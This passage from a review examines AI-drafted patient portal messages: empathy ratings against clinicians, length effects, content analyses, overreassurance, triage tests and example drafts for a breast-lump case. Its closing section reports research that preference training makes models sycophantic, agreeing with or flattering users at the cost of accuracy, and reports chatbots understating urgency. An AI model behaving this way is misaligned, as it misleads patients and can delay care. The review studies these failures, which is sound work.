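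The choice between those two matters because Yan and colleagues found almost no gap, with ratings of 3.98 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the specialists. Howcroft and colleagues calculated SMDs of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the other three studies. If Yan and colleagues' result is counted as zero, the simple average of the four SMDs is about 0.6, well short of 1.02. If the 1.91 from Ayers and colleagues is used instead, the average is about 1.1. This is only a rough check because a meta-analysis weights its studies, but either the two reviews converted the same results differently or the pooled studies were not the ones given in the results section. Richter and colleagues say they had to estimate some missing measures of variance. They also describe the ratio of 45.1% to 4.6%, about 9.8, as an odds ratio, but the odds ratio is about 17.

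Howcroft and colleagues had already included at least three of the four studies, so the newer review adds little independent evidence. The estimate of 0.87 is safer to use, as long as readers treat it as the middle of a very wide range.

### Separating the wording from the name on it

Raters in a blinded test don't know who wrote a reply, but patients see a clinician's name on it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) varied the actual author and the stated author separately. They drew 65 questions at random from the original 195, with both answers to each. Every participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The answer came from either ChatGPT or a physician. In both cases, some participants were told that a physician had written it and others that a chatbot had, so many saw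 a false label. The analysis covered 1,454 American adults who passed attention checks and remembered who had supposedly written the reply.

The average empathy ratings were as follows.

| What readers were told | ChatGPT's answer | Physician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote it | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 2.33 |

Readers rated ChatGPT's answers about one point higher than physicians' answers under either label, and they rated the same answer about 0.3 points higher when it carried a physician's name. The 0.3-point difference is a label effect, meaning that people judge the same text differently depending on whether they are told a person or an AI wrote it. Ratings of trust, quality and liking followed the same pattern. Trust was highest, at 3.94, for ChatGPT's answers under a physician's name, and lowest, at 2.76, for physicians' answers that readers attributed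 to a chatbot.

Patients receive the best-rated combination when a clinician sends an unedited AI draft without saying so. A health system that looked only at these ratings would have a reason not to tell patients about the AI. Ruben and colleagues call disclosure an ethical imperative, even though their results suggest it would lower ratings.

The result for wording is more reliable than the result for labels. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and excluded about 41% of them. Of those who remained, 978 had been told that a physician wrote the reply and 476 that a chatbot did. If the exclusions removed more people from one group than the other, the groups may have differed in ways other than the label.

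To investigate what readers were responding to, Ruben and colleagues also had eleven research assistants score each answer for 13 features on a three-point scale. The assistants did not know that any of the answers came from a chatbot. The biggest difference was that physicians' answers seemed more rushed than ChatGPT's, averaging 2.42 against 1.11. ChatGPT's answers had a clearer structure (2.04 against 1.29), did more to validate the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and showed more signs of attentive listening (2.41 against 1.56). They also encouraged follow-up more and used more collaborative language. ChatGPT's lead in reassurance was smaller (1.75 against 1.46). The two sources used about the same amount of jargon, and the physicians were slightly more directive.

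Groups of these features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's answers resembled one another. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that AI replies to people seeking emotional support were similar to one another.

One exchange in the paper shows that a reply can have such features without addressing what frightened the patient. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta was scared after reading that people not treated for the condition in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the statistic describes people who never get treatment, and that the patient didn't seem to have developed the usual complications. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested that a mental health professional might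 help, but never mentioned the life expectancy figure. The paper doesn't report separate ratings for this pair, but ChatGPT's answer has more of the validating phrases that the research assistants were counting.

Ruben and colleagues also left out answers that asked the patient for more information, which occurred in 12 of the original 195 cases. This was reasonable in a study of single replies, but doctors in such a study get no credit for asking questions, which is one of the clearest ways to show the engaged curiosity that Halpern considers central to empathy. Yan and colleagues did include some excerpts from consultations with several turns. According to Richter and colleagues, ChatGPT did worse than the physicians in those excerpts, both on empathy and overall.

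### Where clinicians did better

The clearest result in clinicians' favour comes from an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) asked 129 adults who were about to go home to read two explanations based on the same clinical facts. The treating ophthalmologist had written one as a routine discharge note, and GPT-5 had written the other from a short summary of that note. Both explanations used the same template, had a target length of 130 to 150 words, and appeared in random order.

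Patients rated the clinician's text at 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's at 3.97, a gap of 0.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.44), or a little under half a standard deviation. The texts did not differ significantly in clarity, usefulness, trust or intention to follow the advice. Of the patients, 36.4% preferred the clinician's text, 33.3% preferred GPT-5's and 30.2% had no preference.

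This trial avoids several weaknesses of the forum studies. The readers were real patients, the human authors were the doctors treating them, and the AI text couldn't gain an advantage by being longer. But the prompt may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. It asked for a warm tone but left little space for sympathy, because it imposed fixed headings for diagnosis, therapy and warning signs and banned closing remarks and the word "we". The patients had also just met the ophthalmologist, and the note may have reminded them of the conversation. A discharge sheet is also a different kind of text from a reply to a worried patient's question.

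The two dermatology studies are weaker evidence than they may seem. Howcroft and colleagues describe one, in which Reynolds and colleagues compared replies from GPT-3.5 and dermatologists. Physician raters found the dermatologists clearly more empathetic. Other raters leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). In the other study, Li and colleagues counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chat transcripts instead of collecting ratings. Dermatologists used more of these expressions in total than Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, though the model used more expressions of compassion. The model's instructions did not ask for empathetic language.

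Patients with more serious illnesses have preferred AI wording. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship* describes a study of adults with cancer already attending a palliative care clinic. According to the study's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), each patient saw two brief empathetic statements about their diagnosis. An AI and a palliative care physician each wrote one from the same instructions. Half of the surveys identified who wrote each statement.

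*AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a summary from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, reports that patients preferred AI statements to physicians' and suggests that positive language may be part of the reason. This is a harder test for AI than the forum studies because palliative care physicians specialize in such conversations and the patients had a personal stake in the subject. But if positive wording explains the preference, patients may have partly been responding to optimism, which can comfort someone with cancer even when the prognosis doesn't support it.

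### The effect of length

A longer reply has more room to acknowledge a worry, explain a result and offer further help, and it may suggest that somebody took time over it. Length may have affected the ratings in a study by Yong and Chua, in which 188 people, most of them health care workers, rated replies to real complaints. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's averaged 76. Median empathy scores were 8 out of 10 for ChatGPT and 4 for staff.

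Across all the replies, scores rose by 0.015 to 0.019 points with each extra word, depending on the measure, so a gap of 162 words would correspond to roughly 2.4 to 3.1 points. But when Yong and Chua analysed the two sources separately, length predicted scores only for staff replies. ChatGPT's replies scored well whether they were long or short. Readers may dislike curt replies but stop caring about length once a reply is long enough. If so, staff could partly catch up by writing a few more sentences.

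Shortening the AI's replies tests the effect of length more directly. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study by Soroudi and colleagues in which medical students rated replies to questions about breast reconstruction. The students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathetic than those of surgeons and advanced practice providers, but its brief replies had no statistically significant advantage. Together with the eye clinic trial, this suggests that length accounts for a good part of AI's lead, though the studies are too few and too different to show how much.

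Longer replies also have drawbacks that an empathy score doesn't measure. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots' replies contained more emotion than physicians' but were also longer and harder to read. A patient who has trouble reading may get less from the warmer message.

### Who rated the replies, and what they were asked

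Patients and clinicians often agree on whether AI or clinician replies rate higher, so the use of proxy raters matters less for that question. Oncology News describes a comparison in which six oncology physicians rated answers to 200 cancer questions from AskDocs. Howcroft and colleagues report that all three chatbots in that study scored higher on empathy than the physicians' replies. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that people with cancer also rated chatbot responses as more empathetic.

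The size of the effect varies widely between studies, even when its direction is the same. Maida and colleagues asked 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis to rate answers to common questions about the disease using the CARE measure, and the SMD was only 0.15. The patients were no more satisfied with ChatGPT's answers than with the neurologists'. In the German study by Armbruster and colleagues, where patients were also the raters, the SMD was 1.44. Even raters with the relevant illness were usually judging an answer to someone else's question, and they didn't have to live with the consequences of following it.

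Studies often asked raters imprecise questions. Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" a response was, so a rater could give a high score for good manners alone. Most studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review relied on one broad question like this, so a rater who liked a reply because it was thorough could easily give it a high score for empathy.

Raters don't always prefer the reply they score highest for empathy. In He and colleagues' study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but the raters found the physicians' answers more useful. They preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. Most of the remaining preferences went to ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model.

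Blinding can also fail, because AI text is often easy to recognize. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience each correctly identified whether a chatbot had written the reply in 69 or 70 of 70 cases. Failed blinding probably doesn't explain AI's lead. Readers in Ruben and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to text they believed a chatbot had written, so correct guesses should, if anything, reduce that lead.

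### Newer models and edited drafts

All the studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 had a larger pooled lead over clinicians than GPT-3.5 (SMD 1.03 against 0.51), but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Later results suggest that the task and the clinicians used for comparison matter at least as much as the model. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both drew fewer negative ratings for empathy than replies volunteered by physicians on Reddit. But in Split, GPT-5 was rated below treating ophthalmologists who explained their own patients' conditions at similar length.

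Few of these comparisons tested text drafted by an AI and revised by a clinician, which is what drafting tools are supposed to produce. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested such text on 15 questions about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, based on invented cases. The revised drafts received higher ratings than text from physicians or AI alone, and the advantage was larger for empathy than for medical validity. The design can't show how much of the advantage came from the AI's draft and how much from the revision. Physicians who revised a colleague's draft, or their own, might have done just as well.

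Howcroft and colleagues recommend trying an approach in which clinicians write the reply and AI adjusts its tone, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, instead of clinicians editing an AI draft. This would save clinicians less typing, and many health systems bought the tools to reduce typing.

### The value of feeling understood

Supporters of AI drafts can reply that perceived empathy is worth having even if it doesn't improve blood pressure. If two messages contain the same correct advice and one leaves the patient feeling less alone, that message is better. Howcroft and colleagues make the more modest point that AI text is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. Clinicians' messages sometimes read as cold, and a patient who gets a two-line answer about a frightening test result may not care that the clinician was sympathetic but busy.

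This is a good argument when the facts are the same. Even then, people seem to value more than the wording. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger discuss experiments outside medicine in which AI responses made participants feel more heard and cared for than human responses did. Given the choice, participants still preferred to receive empathy from a person, even when it was worse. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds the same difference between people's ratings of AI's empathy and their choices. A high rating for an unlabelled reply is therefore weak evidence that patients would choose to have AI write to them. Patients who don't know that AI drafted a reply also can't make that choice.

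### High ratings for harmful answers

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public, 20 from each of five fields. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and told it to answer as a physician. They removed phrases that would have revealed the source. Patients found ChatGPT's answers more useful than the specialists' and rated them higher for empathy, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 2.70. Such empathy ratings support using ChatGPT least when a comforting answer is wrong.

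Physicians then checked the answers for safety and judged a small number of ChatGPT's to be potentially harmful. Patients could not identify these answers and rated them highly, Richter and colleagues report. Patients' ratings therefore can't serve as a safety check. If a health system monitored its drafts by asking patients how they felt about them, it could count a kind, confident but mistaken reply as a success. ChatGPT gave fewer potentially harmful answers than the specialists did, and physicians scored it higher for correctness, at 4.51 against 3.55. The study therefore doesn't show that AI replies are more dangerous than human ones, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

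Mishuris and colleagues, who work at three large American health systems, argue that this finding should matter more in deployment decisions than the size of the empathy effect. They accept that AI replies are perceived as more empathetic, but point out that empathy in practice also involves timing and responding as a patient reveals more, which ratings of a single written answer can't measure. They want trials to measure trust and safety as well as perceived empathy, and suggest tracking what patients do after receiving an AI-drafted message, such as whether they ask follow-up questions, look for confirmation elsewhere or seek further care.

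They also warn that a clinician's review may not solve the problem, because approval becomes a formality unless the reviewer has enough knowledge, time and incentive to look for what the patient can't catch. The danger is greatest when a draft reads well, because the qualities that made patients trust the harmful answers may also make a hurried clinician less inclined to check it.

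## What the drafts say: content analyses and overreassurance

A high empathy rating shows that readers liked a reply, but not which sentences they liked or whether those sentences suited the patient. Several teams have therefore analyzed the content of replies line by line, sometimes with software. Their findings bear on the concern that warm drafts may overreassure patients, offering more comfort than the clinical facts support. This may lead a patient to worry or act too little.

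### Courtesy and emotion in an Epic pilot

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, examined drafts from a pilot at Ohio State University's medical center. Between September 2023 and April 2024, six primary care clinicians and a team of analysts tried Epic's drafting tool, then running on GPT-3.5, on 200 real messages chosen for variety, and rewrote the prompts over several rounds. Two physicians then read 201 drafts from the last rounds and noted strengths and limitations in five areas of medical communication.

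Of the 201 drafts, 26.4% had only strengths, 27.4% had only limitations, and the rest had both. The drafts did best at building rapport, with strengths in 87 and limitations in 35. Typical strengths were courtesies such as "I appreciate your update." They did worst at giving information, where 89 drafts had a limitation, usually because they didn't address what the patient wanted to know. For example, when one patient asked about donating a kidney, the draft explained blood donation.

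Emotion came up much less often. The physicians credited 9 drafts with naming or validating a patient's feelings and faulted 17 for acknowledging them poorly or not at all. (The abstract reports 7 instead of 17, but the paper's tables list 10 such drafts among replies to general messages and 7 among replies to clerical ones.) These numbers are low partly because the physicians judged an area only where it was relevant, and many messages express no emotion. Where emotion was relevant, the drafts fell short about twice as often as they succeeded. In one case, the patient described a long-standing emotional experience with a condition, and the draft didn't mention it.

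Two of the six clinicians left the pilot early for lack of enthusiasm, and the remaining four all voted against adopting the tool. They said that existing features of the record system could do nearly the same things, and that checking and editing drafts added to their mental load. Yet the two reviewers would have used at least part of 56.5% of the drafts for general messages, on average. Clinicians evidently use drafts they consider flawed, so a high rate of use is weak evidence of quality.

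The study is limited by its use of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and by how little of each patient's record the model received. The reviewers had no more of the record than the model, so they couldn't catch a statement that the chart would have contradicted. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate.

### More sympathy and fewer questions

A larger Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared the content of drafts with what clinicians write. The team collected about 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural health system, used nearly all of them to train models, and evaluated drafted replies to three sets of messages, 700 in total. Three small open models (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) drafted replies to all three sets. Three larger models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) answered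 only one set, of 100 partly synthetic messages, because the team kept real patient messages on its own server. No patient received any of the drafts.

The team worked with 13 physicians and nurses to identify eight themes that a good reply might contain, then trained software to detect them. The table covers six of the themes and gives the share of replies containing each. The AI figures are averages for the three small models before any adaptation to the task.

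| Theme | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |
| What to do if things change | 22% | 18% |

The difference in sympathy is small compared with the other differences. The models nearly always told the patient what a symptom or result meant and what to do about it, and they almost never asked anything first. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

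The drafts also contained a lot that clinicians wouldn't have written. For one set of 300 messages, paid clinicians wrote careful replies without the usual time pressure. The drafts included about 26% of the content in those replies, and only about 7% of the drafts' content appeared in the replies. By that measure, a clinician who wanted to send their own version would delete most of the draft.

Clinicians also differ from one another. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved an estimated 24% of the editing, compared with 26% for the best large model, Gemini with a prompt describing the themes. A draft that doesn't match a particular clinician's reply therefore isn't necessarily bad. The drafts' lack of questions is harder to attribute to individual preference, since clinicians asked about symptoms in more than a third of their replies.

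The fault also seems fixable. When the prompt described the eight themes, the share of the small models' drafts that included a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. A training method that rewarded the themes raised it to 29% and reduced medical assessments to 28%, close to the clinicians' rate. Training the models on clinicians' past replies didn't help. Of the resulting drafts, 97% expressed empathy, but only 2% included a question about symptoms.

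### What counts as empathy in a message

*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) found empathy in only 13.2% of clinicians' replies at family practices in Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. The table's figure for clinicians' empathy is much higher, at 85%, partly because the Dartmouth average includes two sets of replies by clinicians who were paid to write them and had the list of themes as a guide. The two teams also defined empathy differently.

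Shetty and colleagues adapted a coding framework designed for face-to-face visits. Coders first look for an "empathic opportunity", a place where the patient states an emotion, reports progress or describes a difficulty. They found at least one in 576 of 1,100 patient messages. Nearly all of these described a difficulty, such as a symptom or trouble getting care, while only 100 stated an emotion outright. A model that responds only to explicit emotional words would therefore miss most opportunities.

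Coders then place the clinician's reply on one of five levels:

1. Denial: the reply ignores or contradicts what the patient said.
2. Implicit recognition: it deals with something peripheral, or tells the patient to book an appointment without addressing the problem.
3. Acknowledgment: it deals with the problem directly.
4. Confirmation: it also conveys that the patient's feeling or difficulty is legitimate.
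5. Shared feeling or experience: the clinician reports feeling the same way or having been through something similar.

Only the top two levels count as expressing empathy, and 68% of replies were at the level of acknowledgment. One of these replies went to a patient whose cyst still hurt and who had asked whether to change the antibiotics. The clinician asked whether the cyst looked less inflamed and explained what they would do in either case. Another clinician told a patient with several injuries, "That's a lot going on, so sorry to hear that," and promised a referral. That reply scored one level higher, though the question about the cyst arguably shows closer attention.

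The framework also lists "providing reassurance" as a form of confirmation, and coders don't have to check whether the reassurance was justified. This is reasonable for a study of how warmly clinicians write. But Shetty and colleagues hope that AI models will eventually apply the framework across whole health systems, and a health system that graded its drafts this way could end up rewarding overreassurance.

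Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, instead ask whether the patient's message calls for empathy at all. Signs of distress, serious symptoms or painful uncertainty suggest that it does, while a purely factual question or a routine request suggests that a plain answer would be better. A prompt that asks for warmth in every draft leaves out this judgement, which isn't easy. Two trained lay readers disagreed about whether an emotional reaction was appropriate for 315 of 1,296 messages.

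AI replies also tend to express sympathy in the same way each time. In their study of online emotional support, Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled phrases with ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validation and advice, and looked for common sequences. The template described earlier matched most replies from the first three models, but only 40% of those by human writers with a background in psychology. When they tested newer models on different posts, it matched 60% to 83% of AI replies and 6% of popular replies by Reddit users.

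Readers rated the first three models' replies at about 4.2 for empathy and the human writers' at 3.7. The posts came from Reddit, so drafts written from a clinic's prompt may follow the template less closely.

Validation, one part of the template, needs care in medicine. The study's definition includes reassuring people and normalizing their feelings, as in "You're not overreacting." Telling a patient that anyone would be worried is nearly always safe, but it sounds much like telling them that the symptom itself is normal, which can be dangerous.

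### Comfort and explanation

Clinical researchers distinguish two ways of reassuring a patient. Affective reassurance means comforting the patient by showing warmth and concern, or by saying something general like "I don't think you should worry." Cognitive reassurance means explaining what is probably causing the symptom, which serious diseases the doctor has excluded and why, and what will happen next.

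Coia and Morley theorize that comfort works quickly but wears off. When the symptom returns and the doctor isn't there, the patient has learned nothing that would help them deal with it. In their theory, comfort can also get in the way of explanation, because a patient who already feels better has less reason to think through the details.

Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed 16 studies that measured both kinds of reassurance during consultations and then followed the patients. They were mainly interested in pain without a clear cause, but most of the studies covered mixed groups of primary care patients. Explanation was associated with better outcomes than affective reassurance was. In eight studies, patients who received more explanation left the consultation more satisfied, less concerned or better able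 to cope. In seven, their symptoms had improved more at follow-up, and in three they later used less health care.

The results for comfort were mixed. Three studies linked it to greater satisfaction or ability to cope right after the visit, and two linked it to lower satisfaction and more concern. In three of the better studies, patients who received more comfort had worse symptoms or less improvement later.

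This doesn't prove that comfort harms patients. Doctors may be kinder to people who are visibly doing badly, and those people tend to have worse outcomes anyway. Two of the three studies adjusted for patients' initial condition, and the third found no link between initial pain and how doctors communicated. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Pincus and colleagues also left out randomized trials, and the trials of empathic consultations described earlier found small benefits.

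A later study by some of the same researchers had results more favourable to generic reassurance, such as telling patients that everything will be fine. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, Holt, Mansell and colleagues (2017) surveyed 318 British patients who had recently seen a GP about low back pain. Those who remembered more generic reassurance felt better able to cope and had slightly less pain three months later. Those who remembered more explanation also had less pain. More generic reassurance went with more depression at three months among patients at high psychological risk, who tended to be anxious, low or fearful about their pain, but with less depression among the others. Fewer than half of the patients returned the second questionnaire, and this difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers statistically estimated the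 missing answers, so it may not be real.

Reassuring statements don't reliably reduce anxiety. *'No need to worry'*, a study of GPs, cites research in which such statements had no effect on anxiety, reduced it briefly or increased it. It recommends that doctors ask what the patient is worried about and acknowledge it.

The risk is greater when a patient may have a serious disease. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people whose earlier symptoms had turned out not to be cancer, or had seemed not to be. Many assumed that later symptoms had the same harmless cause and waited months or even years to seek help. In a study of 242 people with colorectal cancer, diagnosis took 6.8 months for those whose doctor had first told them to keep monitoring their symptoms or not to worry, and 4.4 months for the others. Most of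 the 19 studies were small and asked patients to look back after a cancer diagnosis. Such studies rarely include people whom a doctor correctly reassured and who stayed well, so they can't show how often reassurance leads to delay.

The review found that feeling dismissed also kept people from going back to the doctor, in some cases because they didn't want to look like hypochondriacs again. A curt message therefore isn't a safe alternative to an overreassuring one. *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, an interview study, adds that some patients stayed away because nobody had told them what to do if their symptoms came back.

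That advice is often missing from portal messages. In the Dartmouth study, only 22% of clinicians' replies and 18% of AI drafts told patients what to do if things changed. Some clinicians told the researchers that such advice burdens patients more than it helps them. Emory's prompt also limits precautionary advice.

### Do AI replies overreassure?

There is little direct evidence on overreassurance in portal drafts. Lee and colleagues and Seegmiller and colleagues didn't count false comfort as a separate category. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025) developed a list of 59 types of error for drafts at Stanford. A physician checked 100 real drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 and found errors in 57. Of these, 54 had errors in clinical reasoning and 16 had errors in communication. The team chose many of the drafts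 because an automated checker had flagged them, so the usual error rate is probably lower. Their totals don't show how many errors made a patient's situation sound better than it was.

There is some indirect evidence that drafts overreassure patients. Lee and colleagues cite a study of replies to invented patient questions in which the potentially harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was. The Dartmouth finding that drafts contain far more explanations than questions also suggests overreassurance, because a draft written without information about pregnancy can easily offer a harmless explanation for nausea. But it could just as easily offer an alarming one.

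Better measurements exist for chatbots that answer people directly. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), physicians tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

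In cases with one clearly correct level of urgency, the chatbot's recommendations tended towards the middle of the scale. It understated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overstated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to problems that people could safely watch at home, though it never recommended an emergency department for these.

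The chatbot understated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses, but these covered only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the failures. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not understate the urgency in any of 128 responses. The results therefore don't show that it misses half of all emergencies. The failures occurred in cases where the danger came from how the illness was developing.

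The chatbot's explanations in the asthma case read a lot like overreassurance. They identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing. But the chatbot did not act on this sign, on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences and that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure."

Test results had a large effect on the chatbot's advice, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Given only the symptoms of a mild sore throat, it told the patient to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. When the description included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, it correctly advised staying at home every time. But in a case of suicidal thoughts, where the patient had considered taking pills, adding normal blood results made a crisis-line banner disappear from all 16 responses, even though blood tests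 don't measure suicide risk. Drafting tools often supply the model with recent results, which should prevent some needless appointments but could also lead it to reassure patients for irrelevant reasons.

Other people's reassurance affected the chatbot as well. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. (Whether warm models give in more readily to a patient's own mistaken belief is a separate question, which experiments have tested directly.)

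This chatbot isn't the only one to understate urgency. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a general-purpose model, tested on Japanese case descriptions, repeatedly failed to give urgent advice in response to warning signs. Its authors warn that judging the replies by their plausibility and fluency could easily have missed this. However, Burns and colleagues found that fear ranked as the second most common emotion more often in Gemini's replies than in physicians', which doesn't suggest a general bias towards comfort.

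These tests used chatbots with no clinician reviewing the answers, and ChatGPT Health had to pick a single level of urgency, whereas a portal draft could hedge. The tests show that language models can falsely reassure people and can also send them to a doctor needlessly. They can't show which error is more common in drafts, or how many faulty drafts reach patients after review.

### One message and three drafts

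A sound reply can differ from an unsafe one by very little text, as an invented case shows. A 46-year-old woman writes to her doctor that she found a new lump in her left breast two weeks ago. She had a harmless cyst in the same breast three years earlier. She can't stop thinking about the new lump and asks the doctor to please just tell her it's the same thing again.

Each of the three drafts below opens and closes in the same way. The sentences in bold are the ones that differ.

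An overreassuring draft:

> Thank you for writing, and I'm so sorry this has been weighing on you. **It's completely natural to worry, but most breast lumps are harmless. Since your last one was a cyst, this is very likely the same thing, so please try to put your mind at ease. We can check it at your annual visit in the spring.** Please write back if you have any questions.

An overcautious draft:

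> Thank you for writing, and I'm so sorry this has been weighing on you. **A new breast lump can be a sign of cancer, and I can't assess it in a message. Please go to the emergency department today to have cancer ruled out.** Please write back if you have any questions.

A sound reply:

> Thank you for writing, and I'm so sorry this has been weighing on you. **I can't tell you it's nothing, because a new lump can feel just like a cyst, and I'd need to examine you and probably order a scan to know. Most breast lumps turn out not to be cancer, and this isn't an emergency, but I'd like to see you this week. Have you noticed any discharge, or any change in the skin or nipple? Our scheduling team will call you today. If you haven't heard by noon tomorrow, please call us. If the breast becomes red, hot or very painful, or you get a fever, call us the same day.** Please write back if you have any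 questions.

The first draft's statement that most breast lumps are harmless is true, and the sound reply includes nearly the same one. The mistake is in the next sentence, which treats the old cyst as evidence about the new lump. Patients in the studies reviewed by Renzi and colleagues often reasoned this way on their own, but here the reasoning would appear under the doctor's name. The draft then puts off the examination for months.

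The second draft is also accurate about the risk, but it wrongly sends her to an emergency department, which usually can't fully investigate a breast lump. She would probably spend a frightening evening there and still need the appointment.

The sound reply refuses her request and explains why. Most of its added length is cognitive reassurance, meaning explanation and practical instructions. It also includes a question whose answer could change how soon she needs to be seen. It may comfort her less at first. Under Shetty and colleagues' framework, though, the apology in all three drafts is probably enough to place each at the level of confirmation, so an empathy score wouldn't distinguish them.

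Patient feedback can't serve as a safety check here either, because most women who received the first draft would turn out to have a harmless lump. To find the women whose lumps were not harmless, a clinic would have to follow up patients' diagnoses or have clinicians check drafts against the facts of each case.

A drafting tool also couldn't write all of the sound reply by itself, because it has no information about whether the doctor has an appointment free this week or whether anyone will call today. In Lee and colleagues' study, drafts often contained wrong assumptions about how the clinic worked. The tool could leave gaps for those details, as Emory's does for clinical answers, but someone at the clinic has to fill them in and make sure the call happens.

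## Tests of whether warm models agree too readily

Comments from a patient's family or friends could sway the triage chatbot described above. Patients also have mistaken beliefs of their own, and even a kind reply can do harm if it agrees with one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can lead a model to reassure patients too much, but the model may just as easily agree with a patient who is sure she has a disease she doesn't have.

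### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers commonly refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

Training a language model on raters' preferences can magnify a small bias. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies in which one reply corrects a user's mistake and the other agrees with it, and they pick the agreeable reply 55 times. The reward model learns to give agreement a slightly higher score. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher, so it may end up agreeing far more than 55% of the time.

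Real raters do seem to have this bias. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training was the likely cause. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites the same research as finding that raters prefer sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. It argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the preferred one was better or just more agreeable. That seems too pessimistic, given how much models differ in the tests below. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing training to prevent any increase in agreement while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the normally trained one.

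A patient's message often contains a belief about what is wrong, a fear about what that means and a request for something to be done, and a model can agree with any of these. One example, from the paper on obsessive–compulsive disorders, is a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A sycophantic model may accept that there is a threat, list unlikely routes of infection in an even-handed tone and add some soothing words. The reply sounds balanced, but it confirms a fear that treatment is supposed to disprove.

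### Training models to sound warmer

The main experiment on warmth is by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, with instructions to make the replies sound warmer but keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions with known answers, including one on medical knowledge.

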